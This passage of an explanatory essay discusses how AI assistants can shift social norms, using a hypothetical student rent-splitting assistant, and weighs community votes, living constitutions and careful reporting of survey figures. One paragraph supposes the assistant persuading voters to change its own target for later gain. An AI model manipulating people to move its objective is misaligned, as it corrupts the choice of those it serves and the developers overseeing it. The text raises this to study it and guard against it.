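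Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious, and that a straightforward solution may not exist. Developers must either limit a system to help that is clearly good from every point of view or decide for themselves which influence is acceptable. If a system can do nothing that is clearly good, the researchers suggest asking whether anyone should build it.

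Carroll and colleagues rely on small invented examples, most of them about one person. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. They also assume that developers know exactly how attitudes change. Real developers know much less, so their choice is likely to be harder. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

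### Letting the town revise the target

If developers can't avoid judging which changes to accept, they can leave some of that judgement to the people who live under the norm. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo and colleagues ask how people who continue to disagree can live together. They propose four principles for AI systems: fit behaviour to its context, let communities customise it, keep adapting it, and spread control over it among many bodies. On their account, people can accept a decision they dislike if they regard the process behind it as legitimate, as someone may accept a judge's unfavourable ruling.

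*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a procedure for the documents of principles that some developers use to train AI models. Commitments grounded in human rights and democratic values would stay relatively fixed, while citizens would repeatedly revise the norms that depend on context. The paper outlines a first version for Denmark. In its simulations, the process withstood many participants with bad intentions, depending on how many members of the deliberating group acted in good faith.

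Such a document can leave more or less to the model's judgement. Tomašev and colleagues note that the constitution Anthropic published in 2026 for its Claude models distinguishes clear rules, which are predictable but can work badly in unforeseen situations, from judgement, which can adapt. They expect judgement to cope better when norms change. But a model that judges for itself what students now accept can mistake the results of its own influence for a change in the town.

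Students could vote each year on the rule the rent assistant should propose when flatmates ask for one. Neither a false figure nor a gradual change in wording would then alter the target automatically. Developers would need to know only the result of the vote, but somebody would have to decide who may vote, and most of the students the rule will affect next year may not have arrived yet.

A vote is slower and more formal than the way most norms change. Leibo and colleagues point out in the personhood paper that people learn unwritten norms by watching what others do and punish, and can't change them as deliberately as they change laws. If students changed their practice in October, the assistant would have to keep proposing the old rule until the next vote. An official rule might also discourage some flats from settling on a different one.

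The assistant could still influence the voters. If 48 per cent favour equal shares, persuading another 3 per cent is enough to change the target. An assistant that gained from an easier rule in later years would have a reason to do this. The simulations in *Living constitutions* concern participants with bad intentions, but students persuaded by the assistant would be voting in good faith. Developers could combine the vote with a path-specific objective, so that the assistant gets no credit for effects on its score that come through the vote. They could also have the assistant give every student the same summary of both sides before the vote, and publish it so that opponents can check it.

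### What an assistant that only reports can do

Many assistants have no norm target and only answer questions about the custom. Their developers still have to decide what the assistants should say about acceptance, even though they don't have to choose which kind to reward. Nobody seems to have tested how the choices below affect a norm, so the case for each rests on the models and experiments described earlier.

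Dates and sources help most with answers that make themselves true. "Most students here accept equal shares" can be false when the assistant says it and true a year later. "In a survey of 900 students in March, before this assistant was available, 20 per cent accepted equal shares" stays true or false whatever students do next, and anyone can check it against the survey. A source also lets students see whether the figure comes from their own town or from a model's general estimate for students elsewhere.

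A figure can still influence people when it is reported with its date. If the assistant reports a new survey every term, each figure will be accurate for its date, but acceptance can climb each time, as it did when the developers based each forecast on the latest survey. If the assistant also gave the earlier figures and said when publication began, readers could at least see that the rise followed publication.

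Giving a range, such as "between 37 and 43 per cent", shows how uncertain the estimate is. This may do little to reduce the assistant's influence if students remember only the middle of the range. The width matters more when the model has no local survey. An honest range might then be 20 to 70 per cent, which is wide enough for students to see that they should ask their flatmates.

The assistant can also separate what people do from what they approve of. Suppose 70 in 100 flats split the rent by room size, but only 40 in 100 students think they should. Reporting only the first figure helps to preserve the custom, and reporting only the second may help to end it, as the poll did in the colour game. If the assistant gives both figures, clearly labelled, its developers at least avoid choosing between these effects by leaving a figure out. Giving both also corrects students who assume that everyone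 who follows the custom approves of it. If people in a town have been wrong about one another's views, they may change the custom quickly after hearing both figures, but they would do so for a reason they could check and would probably endorse.

Finally, the assistant could decline to describe the custom. It could say that the rent comes to 400 each under one rule, or 300, 420 and 480 under the other, and let the flatmates choose. This prevents a false figure from spreading and needs no survey. But it leaves pluralistic ignorance in place, and students who want to know the custom will ask someone else, who may be wrong. Even the order in which the assistant lists the two rules could favour one of them. Its developers could easily randomise the order between flats, which would also show whether it affects what flatmates choose.
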